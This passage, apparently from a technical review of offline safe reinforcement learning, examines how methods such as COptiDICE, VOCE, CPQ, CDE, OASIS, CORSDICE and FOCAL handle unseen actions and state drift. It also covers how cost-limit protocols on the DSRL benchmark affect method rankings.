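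The example depends on a narrow policy class and an unfavourable ratio. If the policy could set its probabilities separately in each state, a single record of action 1 in $r$ would be enough for cloning to learn that action. A penalised program would also give a different ratio. With a chi-square penalty and $\alpha=0.5$, it gives both actions in $c$ a ratio of 1, since neither earns more than the other. Their records then roughly cancel, and the records from $r$ favour the good policy by a wide margin. The proposition shows that cloning from a good ratio has no general guarantee, but not that COptiDICE fails in this example.

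Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee for PRO-RL with cloning when the data-collecting policy is unknown. They replace the usual log-probability loss with one based on the total difference between action probabilities, and assume that the policy class contains the penalised program's best policy. The penalty helps because it leaves one optimal ratio, so the class only has to contain that ratio's policy. In Ko and colleagues' example, many ratios are optimal, and the estimated one belongs to a policy outside the class.

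### Policies that rely on missing actions

None of these theorems guarantees performance matching a policy that takes actions missing from the data. Such a policy has an infinite coverage coefficient, and the proofs assume a finite one. With a cap on the ratio, PRO-RL needs no coverage assumption, but its guarantee is then relative only to the best policy under the cap. If a hospital never prescribed the best drug, the learned treatment can be much worse than the best one available even when the guarantee holds.

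Better algorithms cannot remove this limitation without further assumptions. Two environments can differ only in the cost of one unrecorded action, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Both produce the same dataset, so a learner chooses the same policy in both. If that policy spends a share $q$ of its time on the action, its costs in the two environments differ by $q$, and the learner cannot determine from the data which cost is real. To be sure of meeting the cost limit, the learner must assume the action costs 1.

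Assumptions about structure can make up for missing data. In a linear MDP, coverage can refer to features, so an unrecorded action counts as covered if its features are a linear combination of those of recorded actions. Suppose the features of a steering action $a$ are the constant 1 and $a$ itself, and the log contains only $-1$ and $+1$. The features of steering straight ahead are the average of the two, so a linear model predicts that its cost is also the average. If both recorded actions avoid an obstacle in the middle of the road, the predicted cost of driving into it is zero. The theorem is still correct, because it assumes linear costs and the real costs are not linear, but this cannot be detected from the log.

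## Finding the errors from unseen actions that remain

A learner cannot work out the cost of an unrecorded action from the data alone, but it can avoid relying on a guess about that cost. However, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *VOCE* that linear-programming methods have difficulty eliminating the extrapolation errors that out-of-distribution actions cause, because these methods depend heavily on an f-divergence or KL divergence to keep the new distribution near the data.

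### The charge and its sources

Guan and colleagues cite CoinDICE as evidence of this dependence, but CoinDICE evaluates a fixed policy and uses its divergence to limit the weights of the samples. It doesn't search for an optimal distribution or keep one near the data. The claim still holds for OptiDICE and COptiDICE, which both include the penalty in their objectives. Wang and colleagues support the claim better, since they conclude that linear-programming forms of reinforcement learning contain an f-divergence, explicitly or implicitly.

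Guan and colleagues cite COptiDICE and COPO for the difficulty with OOD actions. The COptiDICE paper discusses errors from OOD action values, but as a weakness of actor-critic methods. COPO is a better example of the difficulty, because its training evaluates a cost function at actions the new policy would choose.

The weakest part of the charge is the claim that the divergence leads to these errors. COptiDICE's program, as Lee and colleagues write it, needs only recorded samples and never the value of an unseen action, however small $\alpha$ is. If training did use those values, a soft penalty would be a poor defence. Levine and colleagues explain that errors in the Q-function should not accumulate if the states and actions used to compute the targets all resemble the training data. COptiDICE meets that condition for actions without relying on the penalty.

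Cen, Liu and colleagues (2024) make a more precise criticism in *Learning from Sparse Offline Datasets via Conservative Density Estimation*. They point out that the f-divergence applies only to state-action pairs in the data, so it does not directly correct a network's errors on unseen pairs. Two advantage networks that agree on every record have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. The difference is harmless while the algorithm solves the program, but it matters when a later step evaluates the network at new actions, as happens when OptiDICE extracts a policy.

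The criticism is therefore wrong about how COptiDICE solves its program. Errors can still come from actions that are rare in the data, the fitted policy, and unfamiliar states the agent enters when it runs.

### Actions with few records

A few lucky records can make a rare action look safe, as in the three-action example. The usual sign is an estimated cost that changes sharply when the analyst leaves out one or two runs.

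A better check is to split the runs in half, solve the program on one half and estimate the cost on the other. A fluke in the first half is unlikely to recur in the second. But if an action has $n$ records, each from a different run, the probability that the second half contains none of them is $2^{-n}$, which is 50 per cent for one record and 12.5 per cent for three. The check is therefore weakest for the rarest actions.

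The weights on the second half can also bias the cost estimate, because COptiDICE's basic loop computes each weight from the record's own cost. Suppose an action has a cost of 1 in half of its records and 0 in the rest, the cost multiplier is 0.4, and the chi-square penalty has $\alpha=0.5$. If the action's correct density ratio is 1.4, the loop gives a weight of 1.8 to records without the cost and 1.0 to records with it. The action's estimated contribution to the cost is then 0.5 times its share of the data, but the correct contribution is 0.7 times that share. Averaging the weights of similar records before multiplying by their costs removes this error.

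Even when an action has no recorded accidents, the number of records limits how dangerous the action can plausibly be. If the records are independent, the 95 per cent upper limit on the accident rate is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is 45 per cent for five records, 14 per cent for 20 and 1 per cent for 300. Suppose an accident has a cost of 1 and the new policy takes the action 30 per cent of the time. With 20 records, accidents missing from the data could add about 0.04 to the real cost.

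### The fitted policy's own actions

The policy network can choose unrecorded actions even when every weight is correct, as in the two-mode steering example. Cen and colleagues call an action unseen if it differs from every action recorded in that state by at least $\Delta a$ in some component. With this definition, the earlier distance check becomes a count of unseen actions.

Let $q$ be the share of the policy's sampled actions that are unseen by this definition. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the immediate costs of those actions could add any amount between 0 and $q$ to the average cost, and the data cannot narrow that range.

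The location of the unseen actions helps identify the cause of the errors. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* separates unseen actions inside the convex hull of the recorded ones (the smallest convex region that contains them) from those outside it. No data constrain the value network outside the hull, and the highest-rated actions stayed at the boundary of the permitted range even with layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals.

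Weighted cloning tends to fail inside the hull instead, because the mean of a fitted Gaussian is a weighted average of recorded actions. Unseen actions that cluster at the boundary therefore suggest that the method chose them for their extrapolated values, which can happen when D-CORSDICE picks the candidate with the highest $Q$. Unseen actions in the gaps between recorded ones suggest that the policy network is too simple. Actions inside the hull are not necessarily safer, since the hull includes steering straight into the obstacle.

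### Drift into unfamiliar states

The exact program never visits a state without data, but a fitted policy can get there through a small error, and so can an agent in an environment that has changed. Suppose the agent starts in familiar states, leaves them with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and returns with probability $r$ at each step it spends outside. If $m$ is the share of discounted time it spends outside, then

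$$m=\gamma\big[(1-m)\epsilon+m(1-r)\big],\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\frac{\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma+\gamma(\epsilon+r)}.$$

The next table gives $m$ for $\gamma=0.99$.

| Chance of leaving per step | Never returns | Returns with probability 2% per step | Returns with probability 20% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.0% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 49.7% | 24.9% | 4.5% |

If every step in an unfamiliar state has a cost of 1, a policy with an estimated cost of zero can have a real cost of 0.5 even when it goes wrong in only one step in a hundred. The policy's ability to recover matters as much as its error rate, so it is risky for the program to give zero weight to recorded recoveries.

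When drift occurs, costs start late in a run and the agent's state moves further from the nearest recorded one. Tests on recorded states miss drift because they always start from a familiar state. The most direct check is to run the whole policy in a simulator or a supervised trial and measure the distance to the nearest recorded state at every step. Measuring the same distance between held-out recorded runs and the rest of the dataset gives the normal range.

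Without a simulator or a trial, an analyst can search the log for runs that left the usual states and came back. If there are none, the data provide no evidence that the policy can recover. A learned model of the environment can simulate the policy's drift into unfamiliar states, but it has to extrapolate there.

### VOCE's bounds on reward and cost

VOCE uses Q-functions, so it has to deal with unseen actions directly. It trains one for reward and one for cost and biases each in the cautious direction. Let $\pi_u$ be a distribution of actions to treat cautiously, such as those of the current policy, and let $y_r$ and $y_c$ be the usual training targets. The two losses are

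$$\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[(Q_r-y_r)^2\big]+\kappa\big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_u}[Q_r]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_D}[Q_r]\big),$$

$$\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[(Q_c-y_c)^2\big]-\chi\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_u}[Q_c],$$

where $\kappa$ and $\chi$ set the degree of caution and the states always come from the dataset. The reward loss follows CQL, an earlier method that lowers the values of the policy's actions relative to recorded ones. For a table of states and actions, setting the derivatives to zero gives

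$$Q_r=y_r-\kappa\Big(\frac{\pi_u}{\pi_D}-1\Big),\qquad Q_c=y_c+\chi\,\frac{\pi_u}{\pi_D}.$$

If an action makes up 5 per cent of the recorded choices in a state but 50 per cent of those under $\pi_u$, each round lowers its reward target by $9\kappa$ and raises its cost target by $10\chi$. The cost estimate rises even for a policy identical to the recorded one, because the ratio of the two policies' probabilities is then 1, which adds $\chi$ at each step. With $\gamma=0.99$, the extra cost adds up to $100\chi$ over all future steps.

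Guan and colleagues prove that enough caution gives a lower bound on reward and an upper bound on cost, but only if $\pi_u$ stays within the actions that the recorded policy takes. The proofs therefore exclude unseen actions, even though those actions prompted the paper's criticism of linear programming. For an unseen action, $\pi_D$ is zero and the formulas divide by zero. With estimates stored in a table, that action's estimated reward would fall and its estimated cost would rise without limit. A neural network limits this because it shares weights between actions, but the proofs don't show whether its estimates are still valid bounds.

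The guarantee on reward also requires $\kappa$ to be above a threshold that shrinks with the square root of the number of records, and the guarantee on cost requires the same of $\chi$. In practice, VOCE adjusts both factors by gradient steps, and in one task in the paper, both approached zero as training converged. The threshold is positive for any finite number of records, so factors this small may no longer meet the conditions of the proofs.

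VOCE has a KL limit of its own. In each round it looks for action probabilities $p(a|s)$ that maximise average $Q_r$, keep average $Q_c$ under the limit and satisfy $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le\epsilon_{\text{KL}}$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy. The solution is

$$p(a|s)\propto\pi_\theta(a|s)\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a)-\lambda Q_c(s,a)}{\eta}\right),$$

with $\eta$ as the multiplier of the KL limit. The policy network then learns to imitate $p$, which becomes the reference for the next round.

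This KL limit applies between successive policies, so it does not keep them near the data. If the policy is a Gaussian of fixed width, the paper's setting of 0.1 allows the policy's mean to move up to 0.45 standard deviations per round, or 4.5 in ten rounds. The limit makes training more stable, but any protection against unseen actions has to come from the cautious Q-functions.

### What VOCE's experiments measured

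Guan and colleagues tested VOCE on four simulated tasks, in which one of two robots either travelled to a goal or pressed a button while avoiding obstacles. The button tasks were harder because some obstacles moved. The researchers found no standard dataset, so they collected their own with CVPO, a safe learning method that interacts with the environment. They recorded 10 million steps for each kind of dataset and filtered the runs so that 40, 60 or 80 per cent met the cost limit.

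The comparison averaged three training runs with different random seeds. The baselines were COptiDICE, the constrained version of CRR, and BCQ-Lag, which adds a cost multiplier to a method that chooses among actions resembling the recorded ones. Guan and colleagues report that VOCE earned more reward than all three on every task. It met the cost limit consistently on the goal tasks, but not on the button tasks when few recorded runs were safe, although its costs there were still lower than the baselines'.

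The datasets with more safe runs also had higher average rewards, because the datasets came from different stages of CVPO's training. The main comparison cannot separate the effect of safer data from the effect of higher-reward data. In a separate test on data recorded by a single policy, VOCE got the highest reward when 70 to 90 per cent of the runs were safe. Using only safe runs lowered its reward and in some cases raised its cost.

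Without the lower bound on reward values, VOCE earned notably less reward. Without the upper bound on cost values, it earned about as much reward or more, but exceeded the cost limit on some tasks. Both bounds therefore help VOCE, which evaluates its own policy's actions during training.

These experiments compare final rewards and costs but do not measure extrapolation error in COptiDICE, so they cannot show that unseen actions caused its poorer results. Sparse data, a poorly fitted policy or a badly chosen penalty could have the same effect. A direct test would use a small problem with known transition probabilities and compare three costs: the linear program's estimate, the real cost of the policy given by the program's exact weights, and the real cost of the fitted policy. A gap between the first two would indicate an error in solving the program or estimating the cost, and a gap between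 the last two would come from fitting the policy.

VOCE also needs far more computation to train. Guan and colleagues report 3.15 seconds per training step, compared with 0.036 seconds for COptiDICE. Once trained, both choose an action in well under a millisecond.

### Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

CPQ also keeps a critic, but it is conservative only about cost. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses no explicit policy constraint, because a policy kept close to unsafe data may break the cost limit.

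When its generative model flags one of the policy's actions as unfamiliar, CPQ raises that action's estimated cost towards 1.5 times the limit $l$. The reward critic then learns from the target

$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}\{Q_c(s',a')\le l\}\,Q_r(s',a')\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the estimated cost is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The policy maximises $Q_r$ with the same filter. An action over the limit therefore earns no future reward, which is why Guan and colleagues object that such methods end unsafe runs prematurely. The zero is pessimistic only because CPQ assumes that rewards are never negative.

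Applying the limit to every action separately is stricter than limiting the average cost. In the three-action example, CPQ would exclude the second action, although the best policy uses it 30 per cent of the time. But CPQ does not penalise an action for being rare unless the detector flags it. If the detector did not flag the third action, whose cost does not show in the records, CPQ would choose it every time. The proof that flagged actions end up over the limit also covers only actions that the recorded policy sometimes takes, and the analysis leaves out unfamiliar states because training draws its states from the dataset.

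The experiments tested CPQ on three simulated robots with a limit on total discounted motor torque. Half of each dataset came from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe policy with high reward. CPQ stayed within the limit and earned more reward than versions of BCQ and BEAR (the method of Kumar and colleagues) with multipliers added to penalize torque. The method of Le, Voloshin and Yue, which COPO was also compared against, diverged on all three robots. CPQ's total torque was sometimes well below the limit because the detector had flagged recorded actions by mistake.

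In these tests the cost was the torque, which depends directly on the action. A network can predict such a cost for an unseen action more easily than it can predict a collision, so the results provide little evidence about hidden hazards.

### Limiting occupancy outside the data

Conservative density estimation (CDE), the method that Cen and colleagues propose, keeps the occupancy program but adds an explicit limit on unseen actions. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be a distribution that picks a recorded state and then an unseen action in it at random. The new constraint is

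$$d(s,a)\le\epsilon_{\text{out}}\,\mu(s,a)\quad\text{for every unseen pair},$$

so unseen actions in recorded states can take up at most a share $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ of the policy's time.

CDE also replaces the data distribution in the penalty with a mixture, $\hat d=\zeta d^D+(1-\zeta)\mu$, and uses $\zeta=0.9$ in the experiments. This gives every unseen action a finite density ratio, which the constraint caps at $\epsilon_{\text{out}}/(1-\zeta)$. A network learns the advantages of recorded actions from the data. When its estimate for an unseen action exceeds the advantage that corresponds to the cap, training lowers the estimate. With the mixed divergence that COptiDICE uses on simulated robots, a cap of 0.1 on the ratio keeps an unseen action's advantage at or below $-2.3\alpha$.

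When both are solved exactly, CDE is more permissive than the original program, which excludes unseen actions completely under KL or chi-square. But CDE constrains the network more, by also training it at unseen actions. CDE needs this training to extract its policy, because it reverses the KL divergence used in weighted cloning and so evaluates the ratio at actions the policy chooses.

The cap on unseen actions does not cover states missing from the data. If unseen actions take up a share $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ of the agent's time and always lead to such states, from which the agent never returns, those states take up a further $\gamma\epsilon_{\text{out}}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a cap of 1 per cent, they can take up the other 99 per cent of the agent's time. A cap of 0.1 per cent reduces this to 9.9 per cent.

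Cen and colleagues tested CDE on tasks that rarely give a reward, averaging five training runs. On the three maze tasks it scored 134.1, 146.1 and 210.0, compared with 111.0, 145.2 and 155.7 for OptiDICE. The scores were closer on several simulated-hand tasks with expert data. They then cut the maze and walking-robot datasets to between 1 and 30 per cent of their recorded runs. OptiDICE's performance fell sharply, while CDE's fell much less.

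Cen and colleagues attribute OptiDICE's drop in performance to missing state-action pairs. But a smaller dataset also leaves more actions with only a few records, so the test cannot separate the two causes. CDE changes the policy extraction as well as the constraint. OptiDICE differs from COptiDICE in that it evaluates its network at sampled actions. None of the tests had a cost limit.

The cap can also be too strict. In the largest maze, tightening it left the agent stuck at its starting point or partway to the goal. Tightening the cap can reduce the time the agent spends on unseen actions, but may also reduce its reward.

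### Reshaping the dataset

*OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) changes the data instead of the learning algorithm. It distinguishes two kinds of dataset. Tempting datasets come from policies that break the cost limit to earn more reward than the best permitted policy, so staying close to them leads to violations. Conservative datasets come from policies with lower cost and reward, and a learned policy that stays close to them loses reward.

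Yao and colleagues first tried giving more weight to good runs. This worked when the dataset covered the required behaviour, but not on tempting data, which largely lacked it. Density ratios have the same limitation.

OASIS therefore generates new data. It trains a diffusion model on short sequences of recorded states and their total rewards and costs. Given a recorded starting state and a target reward and cost, the model generates a new sequence of states. Another model infers the action between each pair of consecutive states, and two more predict the reward and cost. BCQ-Lag then learns a policy from the generated transitions.

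The main experiment used tempting data for six tasks and averaged the results of three training runs. The next table gives costs as multiples of the limit, so a policy meets the limit if its cost is 1 or less.

| Task | Imitation cost | CPQ cost | COptiDICE cost | OASIS cost | COptiDICE reward | OASIS reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 2.04 | 1.34 | 3.13 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| CarRun | 1.50 | 1.43 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
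| DroneRun | 3.48 | 2.29 | 3.87 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| BallCircle | 2.53 | 0.73 | 2.83 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| CarCircle | 3.39 | 0.12 | 3.56 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| DroneCircle | 3.29 | 3.16 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

OASIS met the cost limit on average in all six tasks, while CPQ and COptiDICE each met it in two. On CarRun, COptiDICE also met the limit and got a higher reward than OASIS. But the cost of OASIS on CarCircle varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.59. If costs were normally distributed, about 43 per cent of runs on that task would exceed the limit.

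Generated data can still involve extrapolation, because generated transitions may contain state-action pairs that nobody recorded. A model predicts the costs of those pairs, and the policy is trained on those predictions as if they were recorded costs. Before using the generated pairs, an analyst should apply the distance check to them and treat the costs of distant pairs as unknown.

Yao and colleagues support the approach with a bound on the difference in total discounted cost between the learned policy and the best permitted one:

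$$\frac{2C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathrm{TV}\big(d^D(s),d^*(s)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^*}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi^*(\cdot|s)\big)\big]\Big).$$

$C_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step, and TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. The first distance compares the states in the data with those the best policy visits, and leaves out the states the learned policy reaches. Suppose the data come from the best policy, which has no cost, and the learned policy makes the one-in-a-hundred error from the drift table with no chance of recovery. With $\gamma=0.99$, the formula gives a bound of 2, but the real difference is about 50. The bound is reliable only if drift does not stop the learned policy from visiting much the same states as those in the data, as it does here.

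Imitation uses no estimated action values, so inflated estimates cannot explain why it exceeded the cost limit on all six tasks. On three of the four tasks where COptiDICE also exceeded the limit, the two methods' costs were within 12 per cent of each other. Staying close to unsafe data could therefore explain much of COptiDICE's excess cost without any error from unseen actions.

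## Comparing methods on benchmark tasks

The experimenters who tested COptiDICE, COPO and VOCE each collected their own data, so the methods' scores cannot be compared directly. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) provides a common benchmark, DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), with 38 simulated tasks and more than 75,000 recorded runs in three suites.

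| Suite | Tasks | What the agent does | Recorded runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | A simple robot reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes objects or circles; five walking, running or swimming robots move under a speed limit | 51,709 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | A ball, car, drone or four-legged robot runs between boundaries or follows a circle | 14,498 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | A car drives at three levels of difficulty, with three versions of each | 9,000 |

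To collect the DSRL data, Liu and colleagues trained policies under many different cost limits and pooled their runs. Where many runs had nearly the same total reward and cost, they removed some of them. The data distribution therefore depends on this filter as well as on the policies, and it includes many runs with high reward and high cost. A divergence penalty keeps the new policy close to this distribution.

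### Scoring

DSRL scores a policy by its total reward $R_\pi$ and total cost $C_\pi$ per run, without discounting:

$$\text{reward}=\frac{R_\pi-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}},\qquad \text{cost}=\frac{C_\pi}{\kappa}.$$

Here $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest total rewards recorded for the task, and $\kappa$ is the cost limit. The benchmark adds a small constant to the numerator and denominator of the cost ratio to avoid dividing by zero when the limit is zero. A normalized reward of 1 matches the best recorded run, and a normalized cost of 1 is exactly at the limit.

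A policy counts as safe only if its average cost is at most 1, and the best method on a task is the safe one with the highest reward. In one set of results from Kim and colleagues, BCQ-Lag scored a reward of 2.20 on a medium-difficulty driving task, but its cost was 2.79. It therefore ranks below plain imitation of safe runs, whose reward and cost were both 0.82.

### How the protocol changes a ranking

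The standard protocol trains each method for three cost limits and averages the scores. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the limits as 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two suites. Averaging across limits is lenient. Suppose a method produces a policy with a total cost of 17 whatever the limit. With limits of 10, 20 and 40, its normalised costs are 1.7, 0.85 and 0.425, which average 0.99, so it passes despite exceeding the tightest limit by 70 per cent.

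Several later papers instead use a single tight limit, 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other suites. In every suite, a policy that ignores the limit has a cost score, measured relative to the limit, 3.4 times as high under this protocol as under the standard one. Even methods that adapt to the limit can rank differently under the two protocols. Imitation of safe runs passed four of the eight Bullet tasks when Kim and colleagues tested it with the standard limits, but only one in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which sets the limit at 5.

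The number of training runs matters because the score is an average over random seeds. With three seeds, costs of 0, 0 and 2.9 average 0.97, so the method passes even though one of its policies had nearly three times the permitted cost.

The type of policy network also affects the score, even with the same learning objective. At a cost limit of 5, an ordinary network trained to copy all the MetaDrive data averaged a reward of 0.40 and a cost of 3.21, while a diffusion model trained to do the same averaged 0.63 and 5.96. Neither method estimates values or costs, but the figures come from two different papers, so other details may contribute to the difference. A method with a diffusion policy therefore needs a diffusion baseline.

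### CORSDICE under the standard limits

Kim and colleagues tested CORSDICE on all 38 tasks in 2025. They kept the standard limits but used five seeds instead of three and trained for a million steps instead of 100,000. Each entry in the next table is an average reward followed by an average cost.

| Suite | Imitation of safe runs | COptiDICE | CORSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.48 / 1.78 | 0.40 / 0.71 |
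| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.49 / 0.84 | 0.59 / 1.47 | 0.54 / 0.77 |
| MetaDrive | 0.45 / 0.18 | 0.73 / 1.58 | 0.62 / 0.85 |

COptiDICE earned more reward than CORSDICE in every suite, but its average cost in each suite was above the limit. Its cost was clearly under the limit on 12 of the 38 tasks and rounded to the limit of 1.00 on a thirteenth. CORSDICE stayed within the limit on all 38. Kim and colleagues count CORSDICE as the best method on 27 tasks. By the rounded scores, it was the best outright on 25 and tied for first on three more, while COptiDICE was the best outright on three.

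The comparison with imitation is a better measure of what the optimisation adds. Copying only the safe runs needs no multipliers, density ratios or cost estimates, yet it passed 30 of the 38 tasks. CORSDICE earned 0.05 more reward on average in the first two suites and 0.17 more in MetaDrive. It also passed the eight tasks that imitation failed, including three of the four circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet where the constraint was hardest to satisfy.

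Hardest here means the circle tasks on which COptiDICE had its highest costs, between 4.2 and 6.0 times the limit.

The perfect record is partly a result of selection, because Kim and colleagues searched over $\alpha$ and reported the best agent that passed in the simulator. If each of five settings had an independent, even chance of passing, at least one would pass 97 per cent of the time. The other methods got the same search budget, so the ranking is fair. But a team that must choose $\alpha$ from recorded data alone should expect more violations than the table shows.

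### COptiDICE's response to the limit

COptiDICE did worse in the original benchmark. It passed seven of the 23 representative tasks for which Liu and colleagues reported scores, while imitation of safe runs passed 19. COptiDICE's average costs in the three suites were 1.54, 2.86 and 2.22.

A comparison with a later paper suggests why. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* used the benchmark's own implementations of earlier methods where they existed, but set the cost limit at 5. If COptiDICE ignored the limit, its total cost per run, $C$, would be the same at limits of 10, 20 and 40, and its average normalised cost would be $0.0583C$. We could then work out $C$ from the original scores. The next table gives these estimates for the five Bullet tasks that both papers report.

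| Task | Original normalised cost | Total cost if the limit had no effect | Total cost measured at a limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntRun | 0.94 | 16.1 | 16.3 |
| DroneCircle | 1.02 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| CarCircle | 3.14 | 53.8 | 54.1 |
| DroneRun | 4.15 | 71.1 | 75.1 |
| AntCircle | 5.04 | 86.4 | 87.0 |

The last two columns are nearly the same, so tightening the limit to 5 did not lower the cost on any of these tasks. The scores don't show whether the cost multiplier stayed too low or rose without changing the fitted policy much.

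The fault may lie partly in the implementation or its settings. Under the standard limits, Kim and colleagues reported a COptiDICE cost of 1.42 on DroneRun instead of 4.15, and 1.28 on CarCircle instead of 3.14. They trained for longer and chose among several penalty strengths. When they also varied the limit, CORSDICE's cost fell as the limit fell, while the other methods responded inconsistently and sometimes had higher costs under a stricter limit.

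### D-CORSDICE and its rivals at tighter limits

For the single tight limit, Kim and colleagues tested D-CORSDICE, the version with a diffusion policy, on 26 tasks with three seeds. They compared it with three other methods that use large generative models or sequence models:

- The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) treats a run as a sequence and predicts the next action from the history and a target reward and cost.
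- TREBI uses a diffusion model to generate behaviour that fits a cost budget, which can change while the agent is running.
- FISOR estimates from which states the agent can still avoid every future violation, then trains a diffusion policy to seek reward in those states and to reduce violations elsewhere.

| Suite | Tasks | D-CORSDICE | FISOR | TREBI | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 9 | 0.29 / 0.62 | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.28 / 1.36 | 0.50 / 4.31 |
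| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | 0.47 / 0.36 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.56 / 2.45 | 0.63 / 2.09 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 0.43 / 0.23 | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.13 / 3.18 | 0.25 / 1.45 |

Only FISOR and D-CORSDICE passed on every task. D-CORSDICE earned more reward on 16 tasks and FISOR on eight, with two ties. Some of FISOR's lower reward comes from solving a stricter problem, because it is designed to avoid all violations even though the benchmark allows some cost. In MetaDrive, a diffusion model that only copied safe runs matched FISOR's reward of 0.36 with a cost of zero.

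This comparison is less even than the one for CORSDICE, because Kim and colleagues tuned D-CORSDICE themselves but copied the figures for CDT, TREBI and FISOR from the FISOR paper. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* also did not reproduce FISOR's perfect record. With the same limit of 5, it reported FISOR costs of 1.28 on BallRun and 2.52 on DroneRun, compared with 0.00 and 0.55 in the copied figures.

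### Online optimization of the cost multiplier

O3SRL, the method that *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduced in 2025, drops the occupancy program and wraps an ordinary offline algorithm in a search over $\lambda$. It replaces each recorded reward with

$$r-\lambda\big(c-(1-\gamma)\kappa\big)$$

and trains on the result as if there were no cost limit. After every ten training steps, it picks a new $\lambda$ from a short list, usually of five values between 0 and 5. The choice is random, but a rule called EXP3 gradually favours multipliers under which the current policy has a low value. A policy that exceeds the limit has its lowest value under a large $\lambda$, so the penalty on cost tends to rise.

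This avoids a separate off-policy evaluation at each step, but the rule still needs an estimate of the policy's value, and errors in that estimate can affect $\lambda$. The convergence proof applies to an average of all the policies produced during training, while the tested version returns only the last one.

The main experiment covered the eight Bullet tasks at a cost limit of 5, with three seeds and 20 test runs for each. O3SRL passed on all eight, with an average reward of 0.51 and an average cost of 0.16. COptiDICE had an average reward of 0.55 and an average cost of 8.80, and passed only on CarRun. In a separate test on six tasks, O3SRL passed on all six with only two values of $\lambda$ to choose from, but its rewards were slightly lower. Raising the cost limit from 5 to 40 increased O3SRL's reward on BallRun from 0.25 to 0.53.

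O3SRL passed on DroneRun with an average cost of 0.68 over three seeds, but the standard deviation was 1.18. Since costs cannot be negative, two of the three policies must have had costs close to zero and the third a cost of about 2, roughly twice the limit.

### FOCAL

FOCAL, the method from *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), sorts states the same way FISOR does. It trains one network, $Q_r$, to predict reward and another, $Q_h$, to predict the worst future violation. Both learn only from recorded actions.

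The policy is a conditional variational autoencoder, which turns a state and some random numbers into an action in a single pass. For a recorded action $a$ in a state that seems safe, training looks for a nearby action $\hat a$ with a higher predicted reward, by minimising

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2-\lambda_r Q_r(s,\hat a).$$

In a state where a violation seems unavoidable, the second term becomes $+\lambda_h Q_h(s,\hat a)$, so training reduces the predicted violation instead. Each record contributes to only one of the two aims, so no multiplier is needed to balance reward against cost. At run time, FOCAL generates several actions, discards those that are unsafe according to $Q_h$, and takes the remaining action with the highest $Q_r$.

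The paper's argument for this design applies to some divergence penalties too. Weighted behaviour cloning often uses weights that are exponential in the advantage, as a KL penalty does. If the estimated advantage has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the penalty strength is $\alpha$, the standard deviation of the weight divided by its mean is

$$\sqrt{e^{\sigma^2/\alpha^2}-1}.$$

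This is 1.3 when $\sigma=\alpha$ and 7.3 when $\sigma=2\alpha$, so a few overestimated records can dominate an update. When FOCAL was trained with capped exponential weights, its cost rose above the limit several times during training on both tasks shown, while the original version stayed below it. The mixed divergence in COptiDICE and CORSDICE largely avoids this problem.

The DSRL test used 26 tasks, three seeds and limits of 10, 5 and 5.

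| Suite | COptiDICE | FISOR | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (9 tasks) | 0.32 / 6.96 | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.47 / 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | 0.55 / 7.64 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.54 / 0.17 |
| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | 0.63 / 10.26 | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

FOCAL passed on every task and COptiDICE passed on two. FOCAL earned clearly more reward than FISOR in the first two suites but not in MetaDrive, where it also had a higher cost. For 1,000 steps of a walking task, FOCAL took 1.43 seconds, FISOR took about 18 seconds, and COptiDICE took less than one second.

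As with O3SRL, the average can hide a bad policy. On CarGoal2, FOCAL's average cost was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10, so one of the three policies had a cost of about 1.9.

### Which comparisons are like for like

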